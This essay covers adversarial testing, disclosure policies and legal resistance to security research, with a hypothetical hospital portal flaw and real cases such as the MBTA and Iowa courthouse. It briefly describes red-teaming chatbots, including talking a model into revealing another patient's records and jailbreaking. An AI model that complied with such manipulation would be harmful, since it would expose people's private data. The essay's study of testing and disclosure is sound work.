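# Why regulated organisations resist adversarial testing, and what this implies for AI audits

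## What is adversarial testing, and who can order it?

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails, ideally before someone hostile does. The system may be a bank's network, the guard force of a nuclear power station or an AI model that answers customers' questions. The practice grew out of military war games and spread to computer security and, more recently, to AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few AI specialists without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

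The most common form of adversarial testing is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. The scope lists what testers may touch and when. For example, it might allow them to test three websites, but not the payroll server, and only at night. In the official British definition, from *CHECK penetration testing* by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

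Red-teaming gives the attackers more freedom to choose their methods. A red team plays a realistic opponent with a goal, such as stealing customer records, and may use a phishing email, a borrowed door pass or a software fault to reach it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *red team exercise* in its glossary as "a simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions". Penetration testers usually try to list as many weaknesses as they can within the test's boundary. A red team may ignore other weaknesses once it finds a way in, but its client learns whether anybody noticed the attack.

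Attacks on an AI model often consist of words. Testers try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, or into handing over another customer's details. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe their aim as emulating real attacks on whole systems, which goes further than scoring a model on its own. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues for merging AI and security red-teaming, since attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. It adds that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often close a hole in ordinary software with a small change to the code.

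Testers look for flaws, which are weaknesses that can cause harm. In software these are usually called vulnerabilities, but AI needs a broader definition. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts as a flaw any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition doesn't require anyone to have acted maliciously or any harm to have already happened, so a biased answer can be a flaw just as a leaked password can.

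In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the owner first and publishes after a period for repair. An organisation can make this easier by issuing a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP), a public statement of how outsiders may report flaws and what testing they may do, with no promise of payment. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects testers who act in good faith and follow stated conditions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) treats safe harbour as a separate element in its analysis of company policies. This separation makes sense because an organisation can accept reports, and even pay for them, without promising not to sue.

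An audit is broader than adversarial testing, because it is an outside check of an organisation's claims, systems and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification (confirming that a particular claim is true) from evaluation (measuring how a system or an organisation behaves). An auditor may attack the system, or may only read documents and interview staff.

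Much auditing relies on compliance checklists. An assessor confirms that known safeguards exist, such as passwords, encrypted traffic and staff training. This is cheap, allows comparison between organisations, and covers things like backups that a ten-day attack might never touch. But a checklist includes only what somebody thought of beforehand, and an attacker looks for what nobody listed. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while a failed one proves only that those testers did not get in within the time and rules they were given. Whoever writes the rules of a test therefore has a good deal of influence over what it can find.

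### Four routes to a test

A hypothetical hospital has a website where patients read their letters and test results. A patient logs in, opens her record and sees that the web address ends in 48213. She changes the last digit to 4, and another patient's record appears. The server checked that she was logged in, but not that record 48214 was hers.

Specialists call this an insecure direct object reference. The Australian and US security agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA warn in *Preventing web application access control abuse* that such flaws are common and that attackers can exploit them in bulk, since a short script can count upwards through the numbers. Automated scanners often need special configuration to spot them, because the page loads normally and the scanner has to be told whose record should appear. This portal would probably pass a simple checklist.

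The flaw could come to light by four routes. Details vary with the country and the contract, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Route | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | The organisation, in talks with the testing firm | The organisation | The organisation, and sometimes a government body | The organisation |
| Regulator-ordered test | The organisation drafts and the regulator approves, or the regulator designs the test | Usually the organisation | The organisation and the regulator | Normally nobody |
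| Open invitation | The organisation, in a public policy | The organisation under a bug bounty; under a VDP the tester works unpaid | The finder and the organisation | The finder, in coordination with the organisation |
| Uninvited test | The tester | The tester | The tester, then anyone the tester tells | The tester, at some legal risk |

In a **commissioned test**, the hospital hires a firm. British public bodies can choose one from CHECK, the NCSC's scheme of approved companies. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) requires the customer to hand over its security documentation and any recent vulnerability report, explain special restrictions on critical systems, agree a realistic amount of time, and provide for practical needs such as test accounts. For the portal, two accounts are enough. The tester can log in as one made-up patient and ask for the other's record, without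 needing to show any real patient's data.

If the portal was in scope, the hospital then receives a written account of the flaw. The portal may have been left out if an outside supplier runs it, because testing can disrupt the supplier's service. ACSC, CISA and NSA advise customers in that position to ask their lawyers what they may include in the scope. The public learns of the flaw only if the hospital discloses it. The testers have permission, so they face little legal risk while they stay within the scope.

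CHECK firms must send their reports to one outsider, the NCSC, for all but the most highly classified systems. The NCSC uses the reports to monitor the firms' work and to study weaknesses across the public sector, with the organisations' names removed. The firms have told the NCSC that some customers are uncomfortable even with this. The NCSC also urges buyers not to treat the test as a "tick-box exercise", which suggests that the test can become a kind of checklist if the customer wants only the certificate.

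**Regulator-ordered test.** The best-documented model is finance's threat-led penetration test (TLPT), a red-team exercise on a financial firm's live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers and overseen by a regulator. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected firms to undergo one at least every three years. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) sets out who does what when the test is at one of the large banks that the ECB supervises. The bank drafts the scope, then hires and pays outside testers. A test manager from the supervisory side approves the scope and can object to the choice of testers. The bank's defenders do not learn of the test until the attack is over. Attackers and defenders then write separate reports and replay the attack together. The bank draws up a repair plan, which its supervisors assess along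 with the results.

At the end, the ECB attests that the test followed the rules, but it does not certify that the bank is secure. Outsiders hear very little, because the contracts forbid the testers to disclose results and everyone involved refers to the bank by a code name.

That law does not cover hospitals, but suppose a health regulator had the same power. A red team told to obtain patient records might find the portal flaw on the first day and start counting through the numbers. The hospital would then learn whether anyone noticed one account requesting record after record, which an announced penetration test rarely reveals. Or the team might trick a nurse into giving up a password and never look at the portal, and the flaw would go undetected. The regulator would see the findings and could press for repairs, but patients would not be told. The testers would be working under a contract,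 but an attack on live systems can still crash something important, so the ECB wants liability and insurance settled in advance.

In American nuclear power, the regulator goes further and designs the attack itself. Each plant faces a mock commando-style assault planned by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors every three years, and the law keeps the details from the public, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. In April 2026 the commissioners decided that by 2028 inspectors would instead observe exercises run by the operators, as Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

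With an **open invitation**, the hospital publishes its terms and any outsider may respond. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* lists what a vulnerability disclosure policy should contain: how to make contact, what to put in a report, what reply to expect, and what a finder may and may not do. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, promises in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* to respond within ten working days. It offers no money, but welcomes requests to publish once it has resolved the problem. Testers may not access excessive data, violate the privacy of any data the trust holds, or discuss the flaw through other channels. The policy gives no permission to break the law, so it falls short of a full safe harbour.

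Those terms fit the portal flaw badly. The patient who changed one digit found the flaw by opening a stranger's medical record. She could hardly prove the flaw exists any other way, unless a relative with an account let her test it on theirs. A hospital that wanted the report would presumably forgive her for opening one record if she reported it promptly, but not for copying five hundred to show the scale of the problem. If all goes well, the hospital learns of the flaw from someone it did not choose and spends some staff time on it, and the public can read about it after the repair. If the hospital runs a bug bounty, the wording of its scope also determines whether she gets paid.

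**Uninvited test.** If the hospital has no such policy, or if she goes beyond its limits, the patient is an uninvited tester. She decides what to look at and is the first to see the result. If she publishes it straight away, other patients and criminals learn that the records are exposed while the flaw is still open. If she reports it privately, the hospital can repair the flaw before it becomes public. If she is frightened and keeps quiet, the hospital doesn't learn about the flaw from her test.

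She has some reason to be frightened. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) describes eight main areas of US law that can create risk for security researchers. The federal anti-hacking statute covers access to a computer without the owner's permission. Contract law covers the terms of use that a patient accepts when she registers, and defamation law can apply to a published account that gets a detail wrong. The government can prosecute, and the hospital can sue or, more cheaply, send a letter demanding that she stop. Park and Albert stress that risk does not mean liability is likely, and that the law is often unclear because courts have decided few cases. In their experience, organisations with mature security programmes are less likely to threaten finders, because threats discourage later reports, while larger organisations without that expertise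 may be more likely to threaten them. The NCSC advises organisations that receive a report to thank the finder and avoid forcing a non-disclosure agreement on them.

### Regulated organisations and AI companies

A regulated organisation is one that a public authority licenses, supervises or binds to particular duties of safety or security. Examples include banks, clearing houses (which stand between buyer and seller so that a trade still completes if one side fails), nuclear plants, transport operators, public bodies such as hospitals and government departments, and makers of devices such as insulin pumps or internet-connected locks. The people who depend on these organisations usually cannot inspect them, so they rely on the authority to do so. What organisations can be required to do varies a great deal. The European Central Bank (ECB) can make a bank repeat a failed exercise. Under EN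 303 645, a European standard for smart devices, the maker has the much lighter duty of publishing a contact point for reports of flaws.

An AI developer builds a model, and a deployer uses it on customers, staff or the public. One company can do both. Deployers are often regulated already. A bank that screens loan applications with an AI model, for example, still has a supervisor. Developers face less regulation, and Brundage and colleagues judge that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. When a developer does let outside assessors see non-public information, the arrangement most resembles a commissioned test. The two sides usually sign a bespoke contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

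AI also makes it harder to say whose flaw it is. Suppose the hospital replaces its portal with a chatbot that looks up records, and a patient gets it to reveal another patient's. She could report this to the hospital or to the model's developer. The developer would need to know the model, its version and how she reached it. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms do not collect these details in a standard way. If the same trick works on other companies' models, she has to tell each company herself, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. The hospital's best repair would probably be a conventional access control that limits the chatbot to the records of the patient who has logged in. Sinha and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, which do not depend on the model resisting every attack.

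### The forms resistance takes

An organisation that does not want a test can resist openly by suing the tester, threatening to sue, or complaining to the police. It can also forbid testing in its terms of use, or refuse to talk until the tester signs a non-disclosure agreement. Other methods leave hardly any trace. The hospital can keep the portal out of scope, allow two days for a test that realistically needs ten, warn its defenders, delay the test accounts, file the report unread or leave the finder's email unanswered. AI vendors can also declare certain kinds of flaw out of scope. Piao and colleagues found that, where vendors' policies mention AI flaws, the kinds they most often exclude are jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) and hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact).

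Some limits on testing are sensible. A hospital that forbids testers to overload a live records system is protecting patients, and delaying publication can keep a working attack out of criminals' hands until the flaw is repaired. But an organisation that would rather not know about its flaws, perhaps because fixing them costs money, can give the same reasons. Asking what a particular limit prevents helps to tell the two cases apart. A ban on copying patients' records protects patients, but leaving the portal out of the test "for patient safety" is less convincing, because a tester with two dummy accounts could find the flaw without opening anyone's real record.

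## Why might an organisation prefer not to know its weaknesses?

When a test finds a serious flaw, the organisation faces costs beyond the repair. Customers may leave, a regulator may start asking questions, and if an attacker later uses the same flaw, the victims can use the test report to prove that the organisation knew about it. An organisation that never tests avoids all of this unless an attacker exploits the flaw. A short inequality shows when avoiding the test costs less.

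### The arithmetic of a test

Suppose a company runs patient portals for hospitals and is considering a penetration test. It gains from the test if

q(pL − F − D) > c

Here q is the chance that the portal has a serious flaw, p is the chance that someone exploits the flaw if it stays in place, and L is the company's own loss if that happens. F is the cost of repair, D is the cost to the company of the finding becoming known, and c is the cost of the test. Without a test, a company with a flawed portal expects to lose pL. With a test it pays F and D instead, so it saves pL − F − D. That saving is multiplied by q because the company makes it only if there is a flaw to find, but it pays c either way.

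If q = 0.3, p = 0.2, L = 30, F = 2 and c = 0.5, with money in millions of pounds, an unrepaired flaw costs the company 6 on average. If the finding stays private, D is 0 and the left side is 0.3 × (6 − 2) = 1.2. That is more than 0.5, so the company tests. If D is 3, the left side falls to 0.3 × (6 − 2 − 3) = 0.3, and the company doesn't test, even though repairing the flaw would cost a third of the expected loss from leaving it. The company tests only if D is below about 2.3.

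When D is above 4, the left side is negative and the company would refuse a free test. At D = 5, it would pay up to 0.3 to prevent one. This may help explain why some companies pay lawyers to stop outside testers who charge them nothing.

Now suppose that the total harm from an attack is 90, of which the company bears 30 and patients and hospitals bear the rest. Before subtracting the fee, the test is worth 0.3 × (0.2 × 90 − 2) = 4.8 to society, nearly ten times the fee. This sum leaves out D because much of D only transfers money, as when the company compensates patients or a customer moves to a competitor. Even if all of D were a real loss to society, the test would still be worth 3.9.

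The law could close the gap by changing L or D.

| Situation | L | D | Value of the test to the company | Does it test at c = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finding becomes known | 30 | 3 | 0.3 | No |
| The company is liable for the full harm | 90 | 3 | 3.9 | Yes |
| The law protects findings | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Protection also weakens victims' claims | 22 | 1 | 0.42 | No |

Full liability is more than enough in this example, since the company would test once L rose to a little over 33. But D would probably not stay at 3, because a damaging report is worth more to claimants when they have more to claim. With L at 90, the company tests as long as D stays below about 14.3. Protection lowers L as well as D, because some victims who cannot obtain the report will fail to prove their case. The last row shows that a fairly modest fall in L can undo the benefit of protection.

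The inequality generously assumes that the test always finds the flaw and that the company always repairs it successfully. If the test found only half of the flaws, its value at D = 0 would drop from 1.2 to 0.6, barely above the fee. The inequality also assumes that D arises only from the test, although an outsider might expose the flaw anyway. Finally, it treats the company as one person weighing average outcomes. In practice, the head of IT who orders the test may take the blame for what it finds, while the loss from an attack falls on the whole company, possibly after that person has left.

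### Does silence look like bad news?

Keeping quiet about a test can also hurt an organisation. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why in 1981, in an argument now known as "unravelling". Imagine sellers whose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and who can each prove their own product's quality for free. If buyers valued every silent seller's product at the average of 50, every seller above 50 would disclose. Buyers would then know that the remaining products lay between 0 and 50 and value them at 25, so every seller above 25 would disclose, and so on until only the worst seller had nothing to gain by disclosing. If this is right, the portal company cannot profit from hiding a bad result, because hospitals will assume the worst.

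The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information, notice that the seller has not disclosed it and draw the right conclusion. Most patients have probably never heard of a penetration test, and they could not tell a company that hid a bad result from one that never tested. A hospital's purchasing department is better placed because it can demand last year's report before it signs a contract.

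*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed that when sellers can choose whether to test, a law forcing them to disclose their results can lead them not to test at all. Suppose half of all products are sound and worth 100, the other half have a flaw and are worth 40, and buyers pay 70 for an untested product. Under compulsory disclosure, buyers can infer that a seller who reports no result has not tested, so they pay 70. A seller who tests has an equal chance of getting 100 or 40, which also averages 70, but has to pay the testing fee, so no seller tests.

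Without the law, a seller could test in secret, reveal a good result and hide a bad one. If sellers who disclosed nothing still earned 70, this seller would average 85. When tests are cheap, every seller would do the same, buyers would realise this, and a seller who disclosed nothing would soon earn only 40. Sellers who took the test would still average 70, so all of them would test and buyers would learn everything. Compulsory disclosure prevents this because buyers can then believe a seller who says "we don't know".

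Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, came to a more favourable view of compulsory disclosure by distinguishing information that can raise a product's value from information that cannot. The test in this example changes nothing about the product, so it provides only what Shavell calls mere foreknowledge, and society gains nothing from the money that sellers spend on it. In his model, voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information, and it is desirable to require sellers to disclose what they find. If the seller could instead use the test result to repair the flaw for 10, every tested product would end up worth 100, at an average repair cost of 5. The seller would then make 95 less the test fee, compared with 70 for an untested product, and would test even if the law required disclosure.

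Most security findings are useful in this way, which is encouraging for disclosure rules. But the example assumes that the sale price reflects the whole benefit of the repair, whereas two thirds of the harm from an attack on the portal falls on people other than the company. It also assumes that a finding stops mattering once the flaw is repaired, but a written finding can still cost a company money in court years later.

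The owner's prior knowledge also matters. An earlier finding was that compulsory disclosure gives the best outcome when buyer and seller start equally informed. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2020) show that this no longer holds when the owner already knows more, and that voluntary disclosure is then sometimes more efficient. Organisations usually know more about their own systems than outsiders do. A company that has skipped two years of software updates might put its chance of a sound product at only 20%. If it had to disclose the result, testing would earn it 52 on average, while silence would still earn 70. So the companies with the most weaknesses could be the most eager to avoid testing.

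Sellers who choose the test can also choose how much it reveals. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who do not know the quality of what they are selling and can pay for a test. It concludes that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. This may partly explain why the NCSC has to warn buyers against tick-box testing.

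Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, made the seller disclose less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset they know little about, so the seller loses less by staying silent. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of lawsuits over hidden bad news makes firms announce good news less often. They still think that stricter law may be an efficient way to increase the flow of information in capital markets.

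For security testing, unravelling is most plausible where outsiders know that a test took place. Outsiders can know that large banks in the European Union are tested, because threat-led tests are compulsory for them, but the results stay confidential, so customers can infer nothing from a bank's silence. Elsewhere, outsiders rarely know whether an organisation has been tested, so it can remain ignorant of its weaknesses without arousing suspicion.

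### What a written finding can cost

An organisation may prefer not to know its weaknesses because a record of them could be used against it in court. The most direct evidence for this comes from American disputes over documents. Someone who sues a company in the United States can usually demand its relevant internal papers, a process called discovery, but there are two important exceptions. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice, and can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Companies that suffer a breach therefore often have a law firm hire the investigators, hoping to keep the investigators' report out of court.

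The American bank Capital One tried this after a 2019 breach that affected 100 million customers. It already had the security firm Mandiant on retainer to respond to incidents. After the breach it signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work at the direction of a law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it. The bank had failed to show, as it had to, that Mandiant would not have written substantially the same report without the prospect of litigation. The two contracts described identical services, and the first payments came from a retainer that the bank had classed as a "business critical" expense. The report had also gone to the bank's regulators, its auditor and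 dozens of its employees. Capital One did not appeal, according to *Privilege Under Pressure*, a review of such cases by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Clark Hill, a law firm, made a subtler argument for withholding a report on a cyberattack that had led to the publication of a former client's confidential information. It said that it had run two investigations. Its usual security vendor, eSentire, had worked to keep the business running, while a second firm, Duff & Phelps, had worked only to help Clark Hill's lawyers. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (Boasberg, 2021), the judge read the Duff & Phelps report in private and rejected this account. He saw no evidence that eSentire had produced any findings. Duff & Phelps had carried out the only full investigation, and Clark Hill had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. The report also contained pages of specific advice on tightening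 security, so its usefulness to the firm's engineers was one reason the client was entitled to see it.

Companies do sometimes win these disputes. In 2015 a court let the retailer Target withhold an investigation done for its lawyers, because Target had run a separate inquiry into how its breach happened. Capital One itself kept an analysis by the accountants PwC out of court. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the bank's general counsel had hired PwC separately, in anticipation of litigation, to help with the bank's legal duties. So D depends partly on how carefully the lawyers set up the work.

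Many lawyers responded by advising clients to put less in writing. After the Clark Hill ruling, a post on the legal blog network LexBlog advised companies to leave repair advice out of reports prepared for counsel, which should focus on "assisting counsel, not improving data security". *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a DataBreaches.net summary of Greenberg Traurig's review, passes on the advice to assume that privilege will not cover any communications with a forensic firm.

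*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how such advice works in practice, using 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that three quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least three quarters now did not. Lawyers also edited what investigators did write. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether to call a server vulnerable.

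One lawyer illustrated this fear with an example. An investigator recommends nine improvements, the client makes three of them, and a later attack succeeds through one of the other six. The written list then becomes evidence of negligence. Giving the advice aloud lowers D, but it also makes repairs less likely. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that spoken advice gets lost when staff leave, and that reading out thousands of internet addresses over the phone is impractical. They also said that IT teams use written findings to get funding from senior managers. Several lawyers were least willing to commission a report when the client's security had been very poor, so the organisations with the most to learn were the most likely to end up with no record.

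Penetration tests have even less protection than investigations after a breach, because they take place beforehand, when a company can rarely claim that it expects a particular lawsuit. In the case of the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, a court refused to shield technology audits from 2013 and 2014 because they were normal business functions. An article in the National Law Review after the Capital One ruling urged companies to have lawyers direct penetration tests and vulnerability scans too, but Schwarcz and colleagues think this would seldom make the results privileged.

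Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought the danger of discovery was more theoretical than real, although fear of it should be most visible here if it strongly deterred testing. A test report hurts a company in court only if an attack follows, someone sues, and the report described the weakness that the attacker used. D is a large cost multiplied by a small chance. If a finding has a 5% chance of adding 20 to a legal bill, D is only 1, and the portal company still tests. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* cites earlier research suggesting that only 4% of reported data breaches led to litigation in US federal courts, although large breaches presumably lead to lawsuits more often.

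The effect on what gets written down was clearer. Several lawyers tried to prevent negative assessments of a client's security, and one told testers to leave a terrible report permanently in draft. Another said that especially negative reports never reached the client, so the client paid for a test without learning the result. Some lawyers did believe that the lack of privilege deters clients from thorough testing, but Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the interviews how common such deterrence is. They did not interview companies' general counsels, who would probably know about tests that a company decided against.

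Share prices offer another way to estimate D. An event study compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, examined 147 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 software makers. The maker lost about 0.6% of its market value on average, and more if it had no fix ready. For a company worth £500 million, that loss would be £3 million, the same as the D that stopped the portal company from testing. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* analysed share prices around the disclosure of flaws listed in the US national database and found that the effect varied by industry, with no effect in some.

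These figures probably overstate the cost of testing. When investors learn of a flaw, the share price falls partly because attacks might follow, but that risk existed before anyone found the flaw. Share prices fell further when no repair was ready, which is consistent with this and suggests that a company can reduce D by repairing a flaw before announcing it, as coordinated disclosure allows. Hospitals and government departments usually have no share price, so they don't face this loss.

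### Telling a reasonable objection from self-protection

Some objections to testing concern the risks of the test itself and have little to do with embarrassment or lawsuits. A test can crash a live system, expose patients' records or produce a report that leaks before the company has finished the repair. The company can include these risks in the test's cost. If a test of the portal has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs £20 million, its expected cost rises from £0.5 million to £0.9 million. The test is still worthwhile at D = 0, when its value is £1.2 million, but a 5% chance of an outage would raise its expected cost to £1.5 million, which is more than it is worth.

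False alarms are another fair complaint. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that security firms exaggerate problems to sell more services, and that some recommendations are boilerplate. Early theories can also be wrong. In one case a chief executive concluded that attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before that machine was compromised. A report full of such mistakes wastes engineers' time and could mislead a jury.

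One way to judge an objection is to offer a safeguard that meets it and see whether the organisation still objects. If a hospital fears an outage, the testers can work on a copy of the portal, or at night with an engineer ready to stop them. If it fears for patients' records, it can give the testers dummy accounts. If it fears a leak, it can encrypt the report and limit who reads it. If it fears that the testers will exaggerate, it can require them to demonstrate each flaw, and it can add its own reply beside each finding. A hospital whose concern was genuine should then agree to the test, though it may still negotiate over who pays. A hospital that answers every safeguard with a new objection is more likely to be protecting itself.

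An organisation's response to a proposed safeguard can be a misleading sign of whether it wants to know its weaknesses. A small clinic may refuse a reasonable safeguard because it has no engineer available at night. A large company may readily accept one that makes the test useless, such as testing on a copy of the portal that lacks the live system's faulty settings. Interpreting the response therefore also requires knowing whether the organisation has the resources for the safeguard, and whether a tester working under it could still find the flaw.

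Fear of lawsuits is harder to classify. A company that sensibly carried out only three of nine recommendations can look careless in hindsight, but the same list might show that it ignored a serious warning. Banks similarly argue that findings from supervised tests should not be used in enforcement. Schwarcz and colleagues propose that materials from breach investigations should be confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but that companies should have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Legislators could treat penetration tests in a similar way, keeping the tester's opinions out of court but letting victims establish what was wrong and when the company learned of it. A company worried about exaggerated reports would have good reason to accept this, so one that still objected would probably be worried about revealing the facts themselves.

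## How have organisations tried to stop testers?

An organisation that cannot prevent a test may still try to keep the results secret. On 9 August 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), the public body that runs Boston's subway, obtained a court order against three students who were due to explain the next day how to defeat its fare cards. The order lasted ten days. Volkswagen kept a paper on car security out of print for two years. Testers have also been jailed, as happened to two in Iowa over a break-in they had a contract to carry out.

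### Court orders against publication

The Boston students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, were undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MBTA had not asked them to test anything. They confirmed that an attacker could rewrite the data on both types of MBTA fare card. Their professor, Ronald Rivest, gave their paper an A, and DEFCON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, accepted their talk, which they advertised with the question "Want free subway rides for life?"

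On 4 August the students met a transit police detective, who brought an FBI agent with him. According to their court filing, *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response* (2008), they left the meeting believing that the MBTA wanted only a short confidential report, which they delivered. Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), which summarises the court records, adds that they refused to hand over the material for the talk but dropped the line about free rides. The MBTA sued them and MIT on Friday 8 August, after the students had left for Las Vegas. It asked a judge to stop the talk and to bar them from saying publicly that the security of the fare system "has been compromised". At a special hearing the next day, a judge forbade them to give out anything that would materially help someone attack the system.

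By then people at the conference already had the slides. The MBTA had also filed the students' confidential report in court, where anyone could read it. *The MBTA versus (Student) Security Researchers* (2008), a computer scientist's blog post, pointed out that this report gave more detail than the talk. The students had deliberately left an important step out of their slides, which was how to calculate each card's checksum. This number is calculated from the card's other data so that a machine can detect changes.

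The MBTA suggested in court that the research might be a "prank". A week later it asked for five months of silence so that it could upgrade the system. More seriously, it also claimed that its audit showed illegal use of some of the students' cards. On 19 August a second judge lifted the order. He thought the anti-hacking statute probably did not cover a talk, and that the MBTA had not shown enough financial loss. The MBTA dropped its claims against the students in October, and neither side paid the other's costs. In December the two sides announced they would work together on the fare system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had defended the students free of charge, but the students never gave the talk.

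In 2023 four teenagers checked whether the MBTA had fixed the problem. Two of them told the local radio station GBH that the cards still stored their own balance, and that they could set it to any amount up to about $300 (*Four teens hacked the MBTA for free rides*, 2023). The MBTA may have decided that the flaw wasn't worth repairing, because replacing a fare system is expensive and, as one of the teenagers thought, few people would bother with such a laborious trick. This time the MBTA cooperated, and the teenagers gave much of the credit to its new head of information security. But they said that another researcher, who had cloned cards shortly before them, had hired a lawyer because he knew the MBTA had sued people before.

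Volkswagen had more success in England, where in 2013 the High Court forbade Flavio Garcia, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, to disclose flaws that would let an attacker start the company's luxury cars. Garcia had found weaknesses in immobilisers, the devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key. *Research Threats*, disclose.io's archive of legal threats, lists the case. USENIX, which organises academic conferences, published the paper and slides two years later.

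Delay is easier to defend here than in Boston, because a stolen car costs its owner far more than a free ride costs a transit authority, and a manufacturer cannot quickly change a part in cars it has already sold. But an injunction restrains only researchers who obey the court. A thief who had found the same weakness could keep using it, while owners had less information to help them decide whether to buy a steering lock.

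### Who can give permission?

In Iowa, a county sheriff objected to a test that the state's courts had ordered. The Iowa Judicial Branch had hired Coalfire, a security company where Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked, to attack its computer systems and buildings. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that the job covered five sites and that the client specifically asked them to try covert entry after hours. After midnight on 11 September 2019, the two men got into the Dallas County Courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for someone to come. Six officers checked their papers and told them they were free to go.

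Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. The testers' lawyer, Diaz, says Leonard took less than a minute to decide they were going to jail (*Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, 2026). They faced burglary charges carrying up to seven years in prison, and bail of $100,000, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity.

Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test (Reason's *Brickbat*, 2026). He had some grounds, because Iowa's counties own and guard the courthouses and provide space in them to the state courts. The courts' own IT staff also said that the men had exceeded the contract, which they described as a test of electronic access to court records (Associated Press, 2019). Court officials then hired an outside law firm, which found ambiguous contract language and poor supervision but no ill intent. The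 state courts appeared to control security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but the firm could not say whether they also controlled it in the rest of a courthouse.

The testers say they got into every building, often by trivial means, and gave the client a report with suggested repairs. Officials later discovered that the pair had also entered another county's courthouse and the building that houses the state Supreme Court. The Associated Press reported that they went undetected, but the testers remember a state trooper checking their papers in the Supreme Court building.

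Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019 and dropped the case three months later. Coalfire's chief executive did not consider the reduction a "win" (McAndrew, 2019, *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*). The testers sued, and the county and the sheriff settled for $600,000 in January 2026. The settlement does not specify who could have authorised the test.

In October 2019 Iowa's chief justice banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours, when a real burglar would probably come. He also told court administrators to consult sheriffs and other local officials about future tests, which was a more sensible response to what had gone wrong. The sheriff could know about a test without telling the deputies on duty, so their reaction would still be genuine.

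A German programmer got into similar trouble after examining a program for a customer. He found that it gave access to its supplier's database of customers' data. The supplier, Modern Solution, connects shops' stock systems to online marketplaces. With a blogger's help, he reported this to Modern Solution, which denied that there was a flaw but took the service offline. He then published his findings in June 2021. That September, police officers posing as parcel carriers got into his flat and took a PC, five laptops, a phone and five storage devices. He waited nearly a year and a half to get them back.

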